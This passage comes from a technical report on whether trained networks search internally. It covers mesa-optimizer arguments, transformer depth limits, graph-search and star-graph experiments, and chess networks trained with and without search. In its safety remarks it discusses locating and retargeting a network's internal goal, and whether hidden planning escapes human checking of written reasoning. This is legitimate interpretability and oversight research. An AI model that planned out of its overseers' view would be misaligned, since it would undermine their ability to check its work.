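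Vendrov's example of success without search is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, which he describes as superhuman and very unlikely to weigh many possibilities before acting. But *Reasoning is not search*, an essay on a chess game, counts AlphaStar among the programs that never became convincingly superhuman, and says that search is hard to add to all of them. Vendrov also expected that AlphaZero's policy network does not search, but he was less sure because training had taught it to imitate the results of a search.

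### Program length, memory and running time

The compression argument and Vendrov's objection concern different resources, as the comparison below of three ways to choose a chess move shows. The lookup table stores the best move for every position. The brute-force program runs the 8-ply minimax search from the previous section, without pruning. The network has Vendrov's budget, uses each weight once, and runs on a processor that does 10 trillion operations a second.

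| | Lookup table | Brute-force program | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program length | At least 10^40 entries | Perhaps a few hundred lines | 5 billion weights |
| Working memory | Almost none beyond the table | About 280 moves | 100 kilobytes |
| Running time per move | One lookup | 2.25 trillion evaluations, or 6.3 hours | 5 billion multiply-adds, or about a millisecond |
| Quality of the move | Perfect | As good as the evaluations 8 plies ahead | Best in positions like those in training |

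Nobody could build the full lookup table for chess, so anything that plays the game has to compress it. A search program is the shortest compressed form, but it takes the longest to run. The network is far longer than the search program, far shorter than the table, and quick to run. The need for compression therefore rules out pure memorisation, but it doesn't settle whether the network's 5 billion weights contain a search or a great many rules.

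The running times rule out the 8-ply search without pruning. Even if evaluating a position took a single multiply-add, the search would need 450 times the network's whole budget. With the best possible pruning, it would need only 3.0 million evaluations, leaving more than 1,600 multiply-adds for each, so the budget does not exclude a small search guided by good heuristics. But pruning that well would require excellent guesses about which moves to try first, and each decision to skip a move depends on earlier results, which is hard to fit into 50 serial steps.

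Beren's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* describes the same trade-off in terms from statistics. Direct optimization solves each problem as it arrives, as MCTS does. Amortized optimization learns a mapping from problems to answers from many solved examples, which spreads the work of learning over all later uses. For chess, a direct optimizer needs only the rules and a great deal of computation, while an amortized one needs millions of games to learn from and is then reliable only as far as its mapping generalizes. AlphaGo combines the two by using MCTS with trained networks. In these terms, the dispute is about whether learning an amortized mapping can create a direct optimizer inside it. Beren thought this possible but hard for current networks, which have a fixed number of layers and no loops.

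### Wentworth's general-purpose search

Two days after Vendrov's essay appeared, Wentworth (2022) replied in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*. He argued that critics mistakenly equated search with "babble and prune", in which a program generates whole candidate solutions and throws out the bad ones. He agreed that this is inefficient, but argued that people seldom plan that way and that even ordinary route-finding programs use cleverer methods.

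His example is planning a trip to the grocery store. The planner's calendar is tight, so they look for a free slot first. Shops are everywhere, so the choice of shop can wait until they know where they will be. Frozen food has to go straight home, so the slot should come at the end of the day. Each of these steps rules out many plans without listing and scoring them individually.

A program that looks for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle solves subproblems, such as how to reach San Francisco or Sacramento, and builds on the answers instead of comparing complete routes. The standard algorithm A* uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide which subproblems to work on. One way to produce this estimate is to relax the problem by ignoring some of its constraints. In a maze without walls, the shortest path is a straight line, so straight-line distance gives a rough idea of which directions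 to try first in the real maze.

Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves it. Such a process is retargetable, meaning that it will work towards a different goal if given one. This is useful even to a system with a single final goal, because the system can call the same process on each subproblem. The process can also reuse heuristics across goals, since they tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, someone with little free time should look for a free slot first, whether they are planning a meeting or a holiday.

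Wentworth revises the compression argument. He expects training to favour a few general pieces over many specialised ones, because a policy that needs fewer weights leaves the rest free to vary, so more of the possible networks implement it. These general pieces would include a search process, heuristics that serve many goals, and ways of generating new heuristics. He also sees a possible use for this in AI safety, since researchers who could find where a trained system feeds a goal into its search could insert a goal they chose.

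Vendrov agreed that A* is search, since it evaluates millions of candidates on realistic problems. But a person who considers a few dozen options and relies on analogies for the rest is, in his view, "not very search-like". He also pointed out that a broad definition would include Gauss-Jordan elimination, which solves linear equations without trying any candidate solutions. Another reader thought such a definition would include lookup tables. Wentworth answered that search has to be general, which excludes methods that work on only a few problems.

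Wentworth and Vendrov disagree partly about terminology, but they also expect different things inside a network. Wentworth expects a reusable process that takes a goal as input, and Vendrov expects heuristics that map situations to actions. The case for reuse is weaker for transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, observe that a transformer's layers do not share weights. A programmer can write an evaluation function once and call it a thousand times, but a transformer that applies one at several depths within a forward pass has to learn a separate copy for each, which removes much of the saving in length.

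### A chess combination without much of a tree

*Reasoning is not search* describes an online chess game that its author won by reasoning about constraints. He was behind in material, and his rook and bishop were aimed at the pawn on g2, in front of White's king. White was about to move a bishop to g3, which would close the g-file and end the attack.

He needed to move his other rook out of his bishop's way. Most rook moves let White check with the queen on h3 and then close the file. Only three did not, and one of those still let White give up the queen for a rook and a bishop. He put the rook on h5, where White's queen took it. A few forced moves later, he wanted to uncover a check from the bishop by moving his remaining rook, but White could block the check on f3 with a rook protected by the queen on h5. So he looked for a rook move that would cut the queen off from f3. Only the move to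 g4 did, and checkmate followed.

He was struck by how little tree search this involved. At each point he worked out what a good move had to achieve and then looked for moves that achieved it. A commenter objected that alpha-beta pruning also examines few moves when it tries the best ones first. The author replied that programs with pruning still examine vastly more positions than people do, because people can exploit structure that is specific to the current position and perhaps new to them.

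This evidence is one player's recollection of his own thinking, and he may not have been aware of all of it. His account also contains more search than the essay's title suggests. He generated rook moves, predicted White's replies several plies ahead, and rejected moves that failed. But he did not try every move or score each resulting position. A minimax program would have found the move to g4 by evaluating all the alternatives and comparing their values, while he started from the square f3 and worked back to the move.

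### Selection, control and bits of optimization

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, had already argued that "optimizer" covers two different things. A selection process can try any element of its search space, evaluate it and try again, and only its final output counts. Minimax does this with moves. A control process gets one attempt, like a heat-seeking missile that follows a single path and steers by its sensor readings, with every adjustment affecting what it can do next. Controllers can be very effective without comparing alternatives, and Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer excludes them unless they contain a selection process.

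A chess program is a controller that contains a selection process. It cannot take back moves in the real game, but it can try many moves in its search tree before playing. A selection process can also contain a controller. Demski notes that a good search has to choose what to evaluate next, which is a control problem because every evaluation takes time. MCTS uses the UCT formula to make this choice. Demski does not claim a sharp boundary between selection and control, and suggests that they may be two ways of analysing a system instead of two kinds of system.

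Vendrov expects gradient descent to produce something closer to a thermostat than to a depth-first search, possibly with many layers of control. Such a network could still pursue goals very capably.

NicholasKees and janus asked which part of a process narrows down the options. A process that finds one solution among 2^N candidates has done N bits of optimization. Picking one of 1,024 options therefore takes 10 bits, and picking one of the 2.25 trillion lines in an 8-ply chess search takes about 41. If a heuristic leaves only three moves worth considering at every position, 3^8, or 6,561, lines remain, and choosing among them takes fewer than 13 bits. The heuristic has done the other 28 bits of optimization, more than two-thirds of the total.

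A system like this searches, but an observer who expected millions of candidates might miss it. We also can't determine from the number of bits how a system arrived at its answer, because a lookup table also picks one line from 2.25 trillion, without comparing any of them.

NicholasKees and janus describe two ways to get many bits with little computation. One is to compress the search space. Chess masters remember positions from real games better than novices because they see familiar groups of pieces as single units, and the advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. A concept such as a pin, where a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it, covers many arrangements of pieces. A network might search over similar concepts of its own, which researchers would find hard to decode.

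The other way is to search among constraints. If the opponent threatens checkmate, every acceptable plan has to deal with the threat, so identifying it rules out most moves at once. The candidates in this kind of search are threats, which need not correspond to any particular move. The player who noticed that the queen must not protect f3 was searching this way.

### Defining search broadly enough

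Hudson, another forum author, tried to write a definition of search that covered all these cases and still helped researchers know what to look for. He compared babble and prune with two methods that start with different sets of options and update them differently. Gradient descent repeatedly modifies a single option, and binary search starts with every option and discards half at each step. A search may also consider actions, final outcomes, or points in between, such as the narrow passages in a maze.

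The resulting definition describes a process that generates initial options of any of these kinds, repeatedly uses them to generate new ones, and ends by choosing an action. Hudson considered it correct but useless, because it is too broad to guide a test. He suggested looking instead for substeps, such as generating options, eliminating them, scoring them, comparing them without scores, merging several into one, and selecting. Each has a tighter definition than search as a whole, and researchers who found one could use it to look for others.

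The five operations used in this report are a shorter list of the same type. They include predicting consequences and passing values back, which game-tree search needs, but nothing equivalent to merging options. Hudson acknowledged that different combinations of substeps can amount to the same thing. Merging two options, for example, has the same effect as modifying one and eliminating the other. Finding a substep may therefore not show which process it belongs to. Networks may also only approximate parts of an optimization process. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* considers models whose heuristics do this without being "clean" in the way that MCTS is.

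### What experiments could check

The arguments lead to different expectations, some of which researchers can test from outside the network and others only by looking inside.

| Position | Expected behaviour | Expected inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues: diverse tasks favour search | Good results in new situations | Candidates compared against an explicit objective |
| Vendrov: a fixed budget favours heuristics | Results depend on regularities learned in training | Few or no comparisons, except in domains such as random mazes |
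| Wentworth: general-purpose search | Competent pursuit of many goals | A reusable process with the goal as an input |

Strong play in ordinary positions is consistent with all three, so unusual tasks make better tests. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) proposes that a large language model succeeds at a task only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. If that is right, the rarity of a task should predict failure better for language models than for people. The essay compares chess with "chmess", a version with slightly different rules. Success at chmess would count against the theory, but failure would be harder to interpret, because a network could search competently and still predict the consequences of moves using the rules of ordinary chess.

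Comparing networks trained under different conditions is another test. If Hubinger and colleagues are right, internal search should be more common in networks trained on more varied tasks and in networks that can carry information from one step to the next. Vendrov's exception implies that search is more likely in random mazes than in tasks full of exploitable patterns.

The natural way to test Wentworth's position is to find the part of the activations that represents the goal, change it, and see whether the network pursues the new goal competently. Success would be strong evidence for his position, since heuristics tuned to one goal would be unlikely to serve another. Failure would be weaker evidence against it in a chess network, which has only ever had the goal of winning. But NicholasKees and janus point out that even a system with one final goal may need a retargetable search for its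 subproblems, so researchers could try changing a subgoal.

Looking for search inside a network requires deciding what it would look like there. A test modelled on MCTS might check whether the network represents the positions that follow several candidate moves, assigns each a value, and changes those values as it takes replies into account. A network that reasoned like the player in the chess example could fail this test. It might represent the square f3, the queen's protection of it and the line that a rook could block, but not the positions after moves it never considered. The test would also miss optimization that isn't tree search, such as the kind described in *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*. In that paper, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues hypothesise that transformers' architecture biases them toward learning an optimization process that runs within the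 forward pass.

NicholasKees and janus describe this as a general problem with such experiments. Researchers want to know whether a network proposes candidates, but they actually test whether it proposes them in a format their probe can read. A positive result can also mislead. A probe that appears to find "king safety" in AlphaZero's activations may be reading something that varies with king safety, such as the number of pieces left on the board. A causal intervention is a better check, but it is hard to change a network's representation of king safety without also changing much of its representation of the rest of the position.

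## How much search fits in one forward pass

Any internal search has to finish within the network's layers, whereas a programmer can let minimax or MCTS run for hours. Theorists have worked out much of what this limit means for transformers, and since 2024 several groups have tested the limit on small puzzles in which they control exactly how far the network must look ahead.

### Serial steps and parallel steps

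A transformer splits its input into tokens and keeps a set of activations at each token's position. In each layer, attention lets every position read from other positions, and then a small network processes each position separately. The layer processes all positions at the same time and passes the results to the next layer. As NicholasKees and janus point out, information in a forward pass only flows from earlier layers to later ones, so the number of layers limits how many steps can each depend on the one before. Vendrov's budget of 50 sequential steps was a limit of this kind.

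MCTS fits badly into a single forward pass because its visits depend on one another. Suppose a program makes 800 visits per move and calls a 15-layer network on each visit. Each visit chooses its path using the counts left by earlier visits, so it can't start until they finish. The search therefore takes 800 × 15 = 12,000 layers in sequence, while a single forward pass has 15. The program could run some visits simultaneously, but those visits couldn't use each other's results. A search inside the network would also need a much shallower evaluation of future positions, because fully evaluating even one position takes all 15 layers.

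A transformer needs a separate copy of a subroutine in each layer where it uses it. These copies are also hard to learn, because training improves a copy in the tenth layer only through examples where that copy affects the answer.

Shallow minimax is a better fit because much of it can run in parallel. A 4-ply search can generate all positions one ply ahead in one round, all positions two plies ahead in the next, and so on. It can then evaluate every leaf at once and pass the values back one ply at a time. The search takes four rounds to generate positions, one to evaluate the leaves and four to back up the values, for a total of nine. A round might take more than one layer, but the number of rounds grows only linearly with search depth.

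A network has limited room to hold the results of a search within one forward pass. At 35 moves per position, a search four plies deep would require it to represent 1.5 million leaves at once. If good heuristics left only three moves per position, it would have to represent 81. A shallow search is therefore plausible in a single pass only if it is also narrow.

### What constant depth rules out

Complexity theorists study this kind of parallel computation using circuits. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its inputs are 1. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of these gates can solve when the number of gates grows polynomially with input size but the number of layers stays constant. *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025) cites a proof by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that TC0 circuits can simulate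 any transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width.

If graph connectivity lies outside TC0, as most theorists believe but nobody has proved, then no such transformer can determine whether a path connects two nodes in graphs of every size. An ordinary program solves the problem easily by following edges and marking visited nodes, so the obstacle is the number of sequential steps, not the total computation.

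Like the theorems on generalised chess, this one applies to inputs that grow without limit. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) examines how large an input a given number of layers can handle. It proves that a transformer can solve connectivity if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. The usual method is doubling. Each node's position starts with a list of the nodes one step away. In each round, every position adds the lists of the nodes on its own list, which doubles the number of steps it covers, so ten rounds cover 1,024 steps.

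Merrill and Sabharwal estimate that 32 layers are enough for graphs of roughly a hundred nodes and 80 layers for about 2 billion, so every two extra layers double the graph size a network can handle. Widening the network instead would be far less efficient, because the width would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the graph.

Other constructions reach similar distances. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can handle graphs in which no two connected nodes are more than 3^L steps apart, or 27 steps for three layers. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, constructed transformers with k ≥ 3 layers that look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, or 4,097 steps for 15 layers.

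*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) explains part of this power by comparing transformers with graph neural networks. Graph neural networks need polynomial depth for connectivity because they pass messages only along the graph's edges, while any position in a transformer can exchange information with any other.

None of these distances translates into plies of chess. In the proofs, the input lists the whole graph, so every node has a place in the network that can hold results about it. The input to a chess network describes only one position, so the network would have to generate the others and store them somewhere.

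### How written steps and loops lift the cap

A language model adds each token it writes to its input, where the next forward pass can read it. A 15-layer model that writes 100 tokens can therefore run 1,500 layers in sequence, but only the token is guaranteed to carry results from the last layers of one pass to the first layers of the next.

Very small networks can search by writing out one step at a time. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) gives a one-layer transformer that finds the path from any node of a tree back to the root by writing one node at a time. A general graph is harder because it can contain loops and dead ends. Depth-first search handles these by moving to an unvisited neighbour if there is one and going back a step otherwise. Ma and Sojoudi proved that a two-layer transformer can write out the whole search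 with a width that grows only slightly faster than the number of nodes. With a single layer, the product of width, number of attention operations and numerical precision would need to grow with the square of the number of nodes.

Recurrence is another way around the cap. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers repeatedly, which adds serial steps and lets the network reuse one copy of a subroutine. Merrill and Sabharwal proved their main results for looped transformers. Recurrent networks such as those studied on Sokoban also carry their activations from one time step to the next.

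### The star-graph puzzle

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) tests this with a puzzle that a network cannot solve from local clues. The puzzle uses a star graph, which has a start node in the middle and several branches of equal length. The network receives the edges in random order, along with the start node and a goal at the end of one branch, and has to give the path from start to goal.

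Here is a small example with three branches of three nodes each:

- 7–2–9–4
- 7–5–1–8
- 7–3–6–0

The network's input is only a shuffled list of edges, such as 1–8, 7–3, 9–4, 7–5, 6–0, 2–9, 7–2, 5–1, 3–6. If the start is 7 and the goal is 8, the correct first step is to 5. The edges around 7 don't distinguish 5 from 2 or 3, so a guess is right a third of the time. The network could follow all three branches outwards until one reaches 8. It could also work back from 8 to 1, then 5, then 7, which is easier because there is only one way back from each node.

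Bachmann and Nagarajan trained small transformers from scratch, fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large, and also tried Mamba, a recurrent type of network. They trained each model on up to 200,000 graphs of a single shape, with new node numbers in each graph. All of them reproduced the training answers perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than guessing a branch.

The cause was a shortcut that the training method allowed. Language models normally learn by predicting each token from the correct tokens before it. Once the model has 7 and 5, it can find 1 by looking up the edge 5–1, without considering the goal. Only the first step away from the start requires looking ahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. When they gave the models a randomly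 chosen first step, the models followed that branch to its end almost every time, even if the goal was elsewhere.

After the models have learned the shortcut, they can learn to look ahead only from the first step, where training does not reward partial progress. If the correct method combines five operations, each chosen from ten, there are 100,000 possible combinations, and under Bachmann and Nagarajan's assumptions only one gives answers better than chance. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) compares the difficulty to learning parity, or telling whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A rule that ignores even one digit of a random string is no better than a guess. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) repeated the experiment and again found performance at chance.

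Two changes to the training helped. When the models had to write the path backwards from the goal, even those trained from scratch learned the task, because every step was then a simple lookup. The second change replaced the correct earlier tokens with blanks, so that the models couldn't use the shortcut. Most models then failed to learn even the training graphs, but on some of the easier shapes they solved new graphs too. This second result is better evidence about a single forward pass, since the network had to find the first step without writing anything down.

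### Two algorithms that training did find

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a 6-layer transformer to find paths in a single pass and then worked out how it did so. They trained it on 150,000 trees, each with 16 nodes and at most two children per node, to write the path from the root to a given leaf. On 15,000 new trees, it got the entire path right 99.7% of the time. The shortcut from the star graphs is less useful here because the path can branch at several points, which may be why ordinary training succeeded.

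The network works backwards from the goal. Its first layer stores each edge at the position of the edge's lower node and copies the goal to the final position, where the network makes its prediction. In each later layer, attention finds the edge that leads to the current node and retrieves the node above it. The network can therefore climb five edges with its six layers. This is an example of the copying problem, since training had to build the same lookup separately in several layers.

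To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced each layer's attention output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant height above the goal. If the layer only retrieves that node, the replacement should make no difference. On paths of up to five edges, the network kept close to 100% of its performance.

For longer paths, the network runs the same climb from other nodes in parallel. It stores these partial paths at positions it doesn't otherwise need, such as commas, and joins them to the path from the goal where they overlap. A probe recovered the partial paths with a score of about 93 out of 100. Replacing the stored paths with activations from another tree had no effect on performance for paths of up to four edges and very little at five, but hurt it substantially for longer paths. When these methods fail, the network falls back on a heuristic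 and favours children that have children of their own.

This is strong causal evidence of look-ahead but weaker evidence of search. Each node in a tree has only one path to the root, so the network does not need to evaluate competing paths.

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, used directed graphs without cycles, where a node can have several edges leading in and out. The network had to name only the next node on a path to the goal. They measured difficulty by the lookahead, the number of steps the network must search from the start to tell the right next node from the wrong ones. They trained 6-layer transformers on 883 million examples, with graphs of up to 41 nodes.

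The mix of training examples made a large difference. Simple random graphs rarely need a lookahead of more than one or two, and a network trained on them had low accuracy even at five. Saparov and colleagues' "balanced distribution" made every lookahead from 1 to 20 equally common and removed the clues that would make heuristics useful. A network trained on these graphs was nearly perfect on all the test sets. A network trained on lookaheads of up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

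The algorithm they found resembles the doubling method. Each node's position holds the set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges sets that connect, so the range can double with each layer. They reconstructed the important attention operations for 2,000 inputs and found this pattern in almost all of them, but not in an untrained network. But many merges did not use the largest sets available. The network had more layers than it needed for its training graphs, so training did not require it to double the range efficiently. This may explain why it failed on longer lookaheads.

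This method also differs from minimax. It explores many nodes at once but records only whether one node can reach another, so it doesn't need an evaluation function or have to consider an opponent's replies.

As the graphs grew, the share of successful training runs for eight-layer models fell almost to zero. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger models did not reliably need fewer training examples. Letting the model write out a depth-first search made the task easier, and three layers were enough, but training still became harder as the graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that far larger models, looped transformers or a different training procedure might do better.

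### The depth ceiling

Bachmann and Nagarajan's models failed completely, while Saparov and colleagues' searched up to 20 steps ahead. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) argue that the difference comes from the training examples. Each extra step repeats an operation the network already uses, so a network can learn the operation on short problems and extend it to longer ones. They describe the balanced distribution as an implicit curriculum and credit it with near-perfect results for at least 15 steps, and they removed this curriculum from their own experiments.

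They returned to star graphs with 2 to 10 branches, but trained each model on branches of a single length. The model had to output only the first node after the start, which removed the later tokens that had made the Clever Hans cheat possible. To answer correctly, it had to complete the whole chain of steps internally.

Xu and colleagues convert accuracy into a skill score that takes guessing into account. For k branches, it is

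$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

Skill runs from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect accuracy. With five branches, guessing is right 20% of the time, so an accuracy of 60% gives a skill of (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.5. A model has "latent planning capacity" at a given branch length if, for at least one number of branches, it beats guessing by a margin that chance would produce at most once in 100,000 tests. Branches of two nodes don't count, because the model can answer by naming the goal's only neighbour.

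This criterion is easy to meet. On 100 graphs with ten branches, 26 correct answers are enough, compared with about 10 from guessing. The number of steps also equals the length of the branch. In the example above, a network working back from 8 reaches the answer after two lookups, and a third only confirms that 5 is next to the start.

The results for one forward pass were:

| Model | How it learned the task | Longest branch above chance |
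|---|---|---|
| 8-layer transformer, 1.6 million weights | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

The small transformer scored perfectly on branches of three nodes, except when there were ten branches, and scored at chance on branches of four nodes. Models with 16 or 32 layers, wider layers, or more attention operations per layer also failed on branches of four nodes. Constructions by Ma and Sojoudi and others suggest that 8 layers are more than enough for such short paths, so the failures are unlikely to be due to too few layers.

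The training curves suggest a different explanation. Each model first learned to name some neighbour of the start node, which brought its accuracy to chance level. It then either jumped abruptly to nearly perfect accuracy or memorised the training graphs. Bachmann and Nagarajan may have seen only failures because they did not try branches this short.

Larger models handled many branches much better than long ones. GPT-4o solved ten branches of three nodes but failed on two branches of six, a much smaller graph. Adding branches did not always make the task harder. With branches of length five, Qwen3-32B succeeded on four and five branches but not on two, three or ten, and GPT-4o failed only on four branches. A network that solves the puzzle with five branches should have no special difficulty with two, so these failures are probably partly due to chance in the training runs.

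Xu and colleagues couldn't fine-tune GPT-5.4, so its seven-step result, unlike the others, came from prompting. They switched off the model's written reasoning and put three solved examples in the prompt. Its average skill fell from 0.82 at five steps to 0.63 at six, and at eight it did not beat chance. Without the examples, it reached only five steps. In the models they could fine-tune, fine-tuning always matched or beat prompting, so they treat seven as a lower bound for what GPT-5.4 could learn. The tested version dates from March 2026, and newer models may reach more steps.

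The amount of training data also varied, from 100,000 graphs for the small transformer to 10,000 for the 7- and 8-billion-weight Qwen models, 2,000 for the 32-billion-weight ones, and only 100 for GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues think more data alone would probably not remove the ceiling, because performance dropped sharply from one length to the next, but they did not test this for GPT-4o.

### Finding a method and carrying it out

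When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on branches of six, seven or eight nodes, none beat chance. But GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, trained only on branches of five nodes, beat chance on branches of eight. The models could carry out a longer chain of steps, but training on long branches didn't teach them to do it.

Their errors support this. On branches longer than those in training, many wrong answers were nodes further along the correct branch, such as 1 instead of 5 in the example above. These answers made up 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors. A model that works back from the goal and stops too soon would make this mistake.

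Xu and colleagues also measured what share of the small transformer's attention to edges went to edges on the correct branch. The share would be about 1/k if the model attended to all k branches equally. It was close to 1/k where the model had failed, and clearly higher where it had succeeded with three or more branches. With two branches, it was about half either way, perhaps because a model can follow one branch and choose the other if it doesn't find the goal. Where the model had succeeded with four or five branches, the earlier layers attended to the goal and attention moved back towards the start in later layers. This agrees with the backward climb that Brinkmann and colleagues found, but the evidence is weaker because Xu and colleagues did not change the attention to see whether the answers depended on it.

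In a control experiment, the models were trained to write the path back from the goal before answering. The language models learned this within about 20 training updates and almost perfectly solved graphs with branches of 20 nodes, the longest tested. The small transformer also solved most graphs but failed on some with many branches. So the task is easy for a model that has been taught the intermediate steps and can write them down.

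They then trained the small transformer to do without the written steps by removing them one at a time from the start of the answer. With two branches, it learned to perfectly solve lengths of up to six in a single pass, twice the length it had managed when trained only on answers. With more branches, it could not get past a length of three. Its limit therefore came partly from training and partly from its size.

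Ye and colleagues found that training examples can also be too hard. In their connectivity experiments, training on graphs within the network's range favoured the exact algorithm, while graphs beyond it favoured a heuristic based on how many edges each node has. Leaving out the harder graphs led both simplified and standard transformers to learn the exact algorithm. Because the training data affects what a network learns, a failed training run is poor evidence that an architecture cannot search, and a proof that suitable weights exist is poor evidence that a trained network does.

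For AI safety, Xu and colleagues cautiously conclude that if models cannot carry out long plans internally, they have to write them down, where a person or another program can check them. But star graphs offer no partial clues, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that clues in real tasks might help a model past the bottleneck. Chess is closer to the balanced distribution than to training at one fixed depth. Some threats in chess take one ply to see and others take many, so a chess network can learn to look one move ahead before it has to look three.

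## Playing strength with and without search

AlphaZero and similar programs combine a network with an external search, so researchers can switch off the search and measure how much weaker the program becomes. The strength that remains comes from the network's forward pass. Other researchers have trained chess networks on the output of a strong search program so that they play without tree search.

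### How AlphaZero joins a network and a search

At each node, AlphaZero's search follows the move with the highest score under a formula called PUCT, the variant of UCT that uses the policy network's move probabilities. As Crasmaru writes it,

$$\text{PUCT}_i = Q_i + c\,P_i\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n_i}$$

Here Q_i is the average value of the positions the search has reached through move i, P_i is the probability the policy network gives the move, n_i is the number of visits to it, N is the total number of visits to all moves at that node, and c is a constant.

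If c = 1.5 and the moves at a node have had 25 visits in total, a move with a probability of 0.6, 15 visits and an average value of 0.55 scores 0.55 + 0.28 = 0.83. Another move with a probability of 0.1, one visit and a value of 0.50 scores 0.50 + 0.38 = 0.88, so the program tries the second move next. A move with a probability of 0.001 would get a bonus of less than 0.01 even if the program had never tried it. PUCT can therefore ignore moves to which the policy gives a very low probability, whereas standard UCT has to try every move at a node once before it can compare them.

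The search also provides the training data. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes how this works in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. The program plays games against itself, searching before every move. Training then adjusts the policy to match the share of visits each move received at the root, and the value estimate to match the game's final result.

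Suppose the policy gives a sacrifice a probability of 10%, but the search finds that the sacrifice wins and gives it 640 of the 800 visits. Training then pushes the policy's probability towards 80%. The next search starts from a better guess and can use its visits further down the tree. Each round therefore stores some of the search's result in the weights. But the visit counts record only how many visits each move at the root received, not the lines the search examined, so the network has to learn its own way of reaching the same answer.

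### A transformer taught by Stockfish

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play chess if it learned from a search program but did not search a tree itself. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess program, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which at 50 milliseconds each would have taken a single computer about 24 years.

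Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers to predict these values, the largest with 270 million weights and 16 layers. To choose a move, a program used the network to predict the value of each legal move and played the one with the highest value. They then ran a tournament between their transformers, Stockfish, AlphaZero and Leela, with 400 games for each pair. The results are in Elo, a rating scale on which a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76%, counting draws as half.

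| Player | Work done outside the network | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Lists the legal moves | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy only | None | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | One-ply search | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, full | MCTS, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | None | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | One-ply search | 2418 | 95.9% |
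| Leela, full | MCTS, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | Full search | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 s per position | Full search | 2935 | 100.0% |

Search made both self-taught programs much stronger. It added 693 Elo points to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to Leela's, so the full programs would be expected to score 98% and 96%, respectively, against their own policies. The one-ply players achieved less than a third of that gain.

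The two versions of Stockfish show how much it matters where a search spends its time. The version that supplied the training values searched each legal move for 50 milliseconds, or about 1.5 seconds per position. The other version had the same total time but could divide it freely among the moves, and it was 224 points stronger.

The transformer finished 412 points behind its teacher. Memorisation cannot explain how well it played, because only 1.33% of the test puzzles' starting positions appeared in its training data and it had to find every move of a solution to get credit. It came within 0.2 percentage points of AlphaZero with full search on these puzzles, but was 171 points weaker in games.

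Ruoss and colleagues urge caution when comparing different families of programs. Their transformer saw only the current position, while the other programs also received the earlier moves, and the training methods differed. Comparing one program with and without search is safer because the network stays the same.

They also tested whether more layers help, since a deeper network could in principle carry out more steps of a search. In smaller models with equal numbers of weights, puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with 2 layers, 40.5% with 4, 79.5% with 8, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32, so it did not rise steadily with depth. Some depth clearly helps, but it would help a network apply complicated heuristics as well as carry out a search.

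### How searchless the players were

A value-only player examines every legal move one ply ahead, even though papers often call all of these players "searchless". A program generates the moves, applies the rules to get the resulting positions and selects the best move, so the network performs only one of the five operations, evaluation. The first report on the Chessformer, a transformer that Leela's developers designed for chess, describes this method as emulating a depth-1 search (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024, *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*).

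Ruoss and colleagues' main transformer had slightly less help, because it received the current position and a proposed move and had to work out how the move would change the board. They compared it with a second network that received the resulting position and a third that output the best move directly. With 40 million training examples each, the first two were about equally strong, at 252 and 264 points above the third. Working out the effect of a single given move therefore doesn't seem to be very hard for a network.

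However, the 250-point gap doesn't measure the benefit of looking one ply ahead. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the third network did worse largely because its training data contained only the best move in each position. The other two also learned how bad the alternatives were.

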